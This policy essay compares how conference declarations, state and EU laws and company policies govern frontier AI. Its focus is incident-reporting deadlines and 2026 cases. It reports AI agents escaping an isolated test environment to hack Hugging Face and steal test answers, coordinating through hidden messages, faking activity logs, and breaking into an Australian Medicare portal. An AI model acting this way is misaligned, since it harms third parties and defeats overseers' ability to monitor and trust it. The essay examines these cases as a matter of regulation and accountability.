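A company can do fairly well on one of these scales and badly on another. The tracker measures companies against their Seoul promises, which were modest. SaferAI measures them against a demanding standard of risk management, and even the best company was weak by that standard. All the graders also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a developer with good documents and careless staff could get a better grade than a careful one that publishes little.

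In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organisations. This was consistent with the Seoul pledge on intolerable risks. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the decision, and that another company might have released the model for commercial reasons.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Conference texts | Laws | Company policies |
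|---|---|---|---|
| Bindingness | None in law | Binding within the jurisdiction | Voluntary, unless a law such as SB 53 enforces them |
| Precision | Mostly general aims | Exact sizes, deadlines and fines, but little on what counts as safe enough | Most detailed on dangerous abilities |
| Speed | Weeks to two years | One year for SB 53 after an earlier bill failed; more than five from the AI Act's proposal to enforcement | Days, for loosening as well as tightening |
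| Coverage | Whoever signs | Developers above a size threshold that do business there | One company, often including unreleased models |
| Verification | None agreed in the Paris Call | Documents and model access in the EU, audits in Illinois from 2027, little in California | The company, or outsiders it invites |
| Penalty | Criticism | Up to 3 per cent of turnover in the EU, or €15 million if higher; up to $1 million per violation in California | Criticism or loss of customers |

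For a company with annual sales of $20 billion, the largest possible European fine in the table is 600 times as large as a $1 million fine in California, which would be 0.005 per cent of sales. California can fine a company for several violations, but would need hundreds to reach a comparable sum. Such a company might worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit than about the fine.

Laws are precise about what officials can count. A regulator can check whether a developer filed a report within 15 days or used more than 10^26 FLOPs. Defining in a statute when a model has become too good at writing attack code is much harder, and lawmakers have mostly left such definitions to companies. Conferences could help because scientists who meet without an employer's instructions can propose thresholds that no single company chose. The Beijing red lines were an attempt to do this, but no government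 has adopted them as law.

### Reporting serious incidents: the texts and the deadlines

Nearly everyone agrees that developers should report serious incidents. The Call for Control and the Paris Call both support this without setting a deadline, while the laws and the EU's code set deadlines.

| Text | Urgent cases | Other cases | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |
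| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days | State authorities |

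A reporting deadline applies only if the law covers the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether American state laws required OpenAI to report the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure how well its models could hack, and had confined the models to an isolated environment. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

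California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" the same way, with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the developer was not testing for that behaviour and the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have been deceptive and that OpenAI had not been testing for an attack on a real company. They found the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to establish, and concluded that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

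California's officials agreed. On 10 August 2026 a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Later that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the hidden message board, and 700 had joined the attack. Faked logs are much stronger evidence of deception than anything the public knew in July. It is unclear whether they would have changed the state's answer, because the condition about catastrophic risk would still apply. But the case shows a flaw in the definition, since a developer or official may need a full investigation to find out whether anyone has to report.

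Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. A company could send a short notice first and the details later. This would produce more reports, some of them unimportant, but a short notice takes little effort to write.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, American time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare portal, though OpenAI found no evidence that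 it had seen patients' records.

OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past training and evaluation runs. It told Australia on 10 September, Australian time, by emailing a public inbox for cybersecurity tips. That was 29 days after 12 August and 84 days after the breach. Counting from 12 August, New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach on 17 August, and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August.

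None of these deadlines clearly applied. New York's law was not yet in force, and California's definition generally requires physical injury, very large damage or deception of the developer. A report under any of the three laws would have gone to authorities in Albany, Brussels or Sacramento, and Australia's government would have learned of the breach only if one of them had passed the report on. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with countries outside the EU, but only under a confidentiality agreement. These gaps are a good argument for an international alert system, which the Paris signatories have so far only agreed to explore.

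OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026).

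The Australian government was slow as well. Its staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after OpenAI's email. A stricter deadline for companies would not have prevented this delay. Governments also need a contact point with staff on duty at all hours who know whom to call. Australia's government now plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

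### Europe's first enforcement case

The EU's rules define a serious incident more broadly than the American ones, but their scope is also in dispute. On 31 July 2026, two days before its new powers took effect, the Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and made formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first such requests to model developers to 24 August.

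Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and therefore does not cover models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the investigation as a test of this argument. If the lawyers are right, the EU could supervise a model closely after its release but not during the months when its developer removes its safeguards to test what it can do.

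The severity at which a company must report an incident is also unclear. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Yet OpenAI had filed at least one report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). A company with such a record may be choosing what suits it, or it may not know what the law requires. A published list of examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

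In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the EU to develop its own ways to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves.

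### How the routes borrow from one another

CSIS compared nine texts: six American state bills, the EU's code, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's proposal for legislators. Under all nine, developers should assess and reduce risks, and write and publish a safety framework. The companies that made the Seoul commitments promised this in 2024, a year before California's SB 53 made it a legal duty. SB 53 also requires companies to address national and international standards in their frameworks, so guidance from the network of AI safety institutes could gain some legal weight in California if companies adopt it.

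American law has influenced European law too. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold based on training computation. Most state bills adopted it, and the negotiators of the AI Act used it as a benchmark. CSIS therefore describes the American and European texts as developing together, because many of the same companies, academics and campaigners worked on them, and rejects the idea that the EU simply exported its rules.

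Several of these people also worked on the international assessments. Bengio supported SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and then helped lead the writing of the EU's code. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, was one of four experts who advised California on its November recommendations. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the Safety Report, co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53. It justifies the law with the "evidence dilemma", a central idea of the Safety Report. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that later laws can build on.

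UNESCO's Recommendation is not among the nine texts, and the comparison offers no sign that it shaped the rules for frontier models.

### Does only law change behaviour?

Events in 2026 contradict the strong form of this claim. Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI paused work on Astra, both without a legal order. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face breach, although California's law did not require it to.

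However, that disclosure was less voluntary than it seems. Hugging Face had detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI also set the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. They also agreed not to study how well the company's safeguards had worked. An authority with the power to investigate would not have to accept such conditions.

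The clearest effect of law so far is that regulators can demand more information from companies. When the AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, it could require more under threat of a fine. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it is not yet known whether this also makes models safer. California's experience suggests that a law with a narrow definition and little verification may change behaviour less than a company policy that staff take seriously.

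Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, believes that this stricter bill would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It would have required yearly audits, a means of shutting models down, and incident reports within 72 hours. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, and no one can know whether an auditor would have noticed the agents' hidden messages. But an auditor that OpenAI was legally required to hire would probably have had a better chance than outsiders who arrived after the attack.

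### Do companies alone know enough to set the rules?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) accepts that companies hold much of the relevant expertise. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that had written test procedures into law in 2023 would now be enforcing tests that current models can recognise.

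Companies do not always know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach, and Hugging Face shut out the intruders days before OpenAI connected them with its own tests. Outsiders then helped a good deal in explaining the attack, even with limited access. Expertise also does not settle how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may estimate that an experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging a hospital's computers, but the hospital and its patients have a stronger claim to decide whether the experiment is worth the risk.

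OpenAI no longer argues that companies should be left to regulate themselves. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but after the summer's incidents it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request may be partly self-interested, since large developers can afford audits more easily than small rivals. Still, a leading developer's request for stricter rules makes it hard to argue that legislators know too little to set them.

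### Do soft norms prepare the ground for law?

Safety frameworks are the best example for this claim. Companies promised them at the Seoul summit, many had published them by early 2025, and legislators in three states then made them compulsory. Each step made the next easier, because a company can hardly call a duty impossible if it already fulfils it. The summit was only one cause, though. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks months earlier, and the laws might have followed from company practice alone.

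Soft norms can also limit what a law contains. The state bills that passed mostly require what leading companies were already doing, and legislators dropped the parts that companies opposed. New York removed a ban on deploying high-risk models and a requirement to hire outside evaluators. California also removed mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which other states copied the mild final version of SB 53. Illinois still went further by keeping its audit requirement.

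The shutdown switch fits the claim less well. California's legislature passed a requirement for one in 2024 as part of SB 1047, before any conference text contained such a pledge, but Newsom vetoed the bill. By June 2026, none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined included the requirement. Developers then promised shutdown mechanisms in the Paris Call on 9 November, and nine days later California's report recommended emergency shutdown powers. The Paris Call cannot have influenced the report much in that time, and Newsom had already asked for advice on how to shut down dangerous models. The summer's break-ins are a likelier cause of both the pledge and the recommendation.
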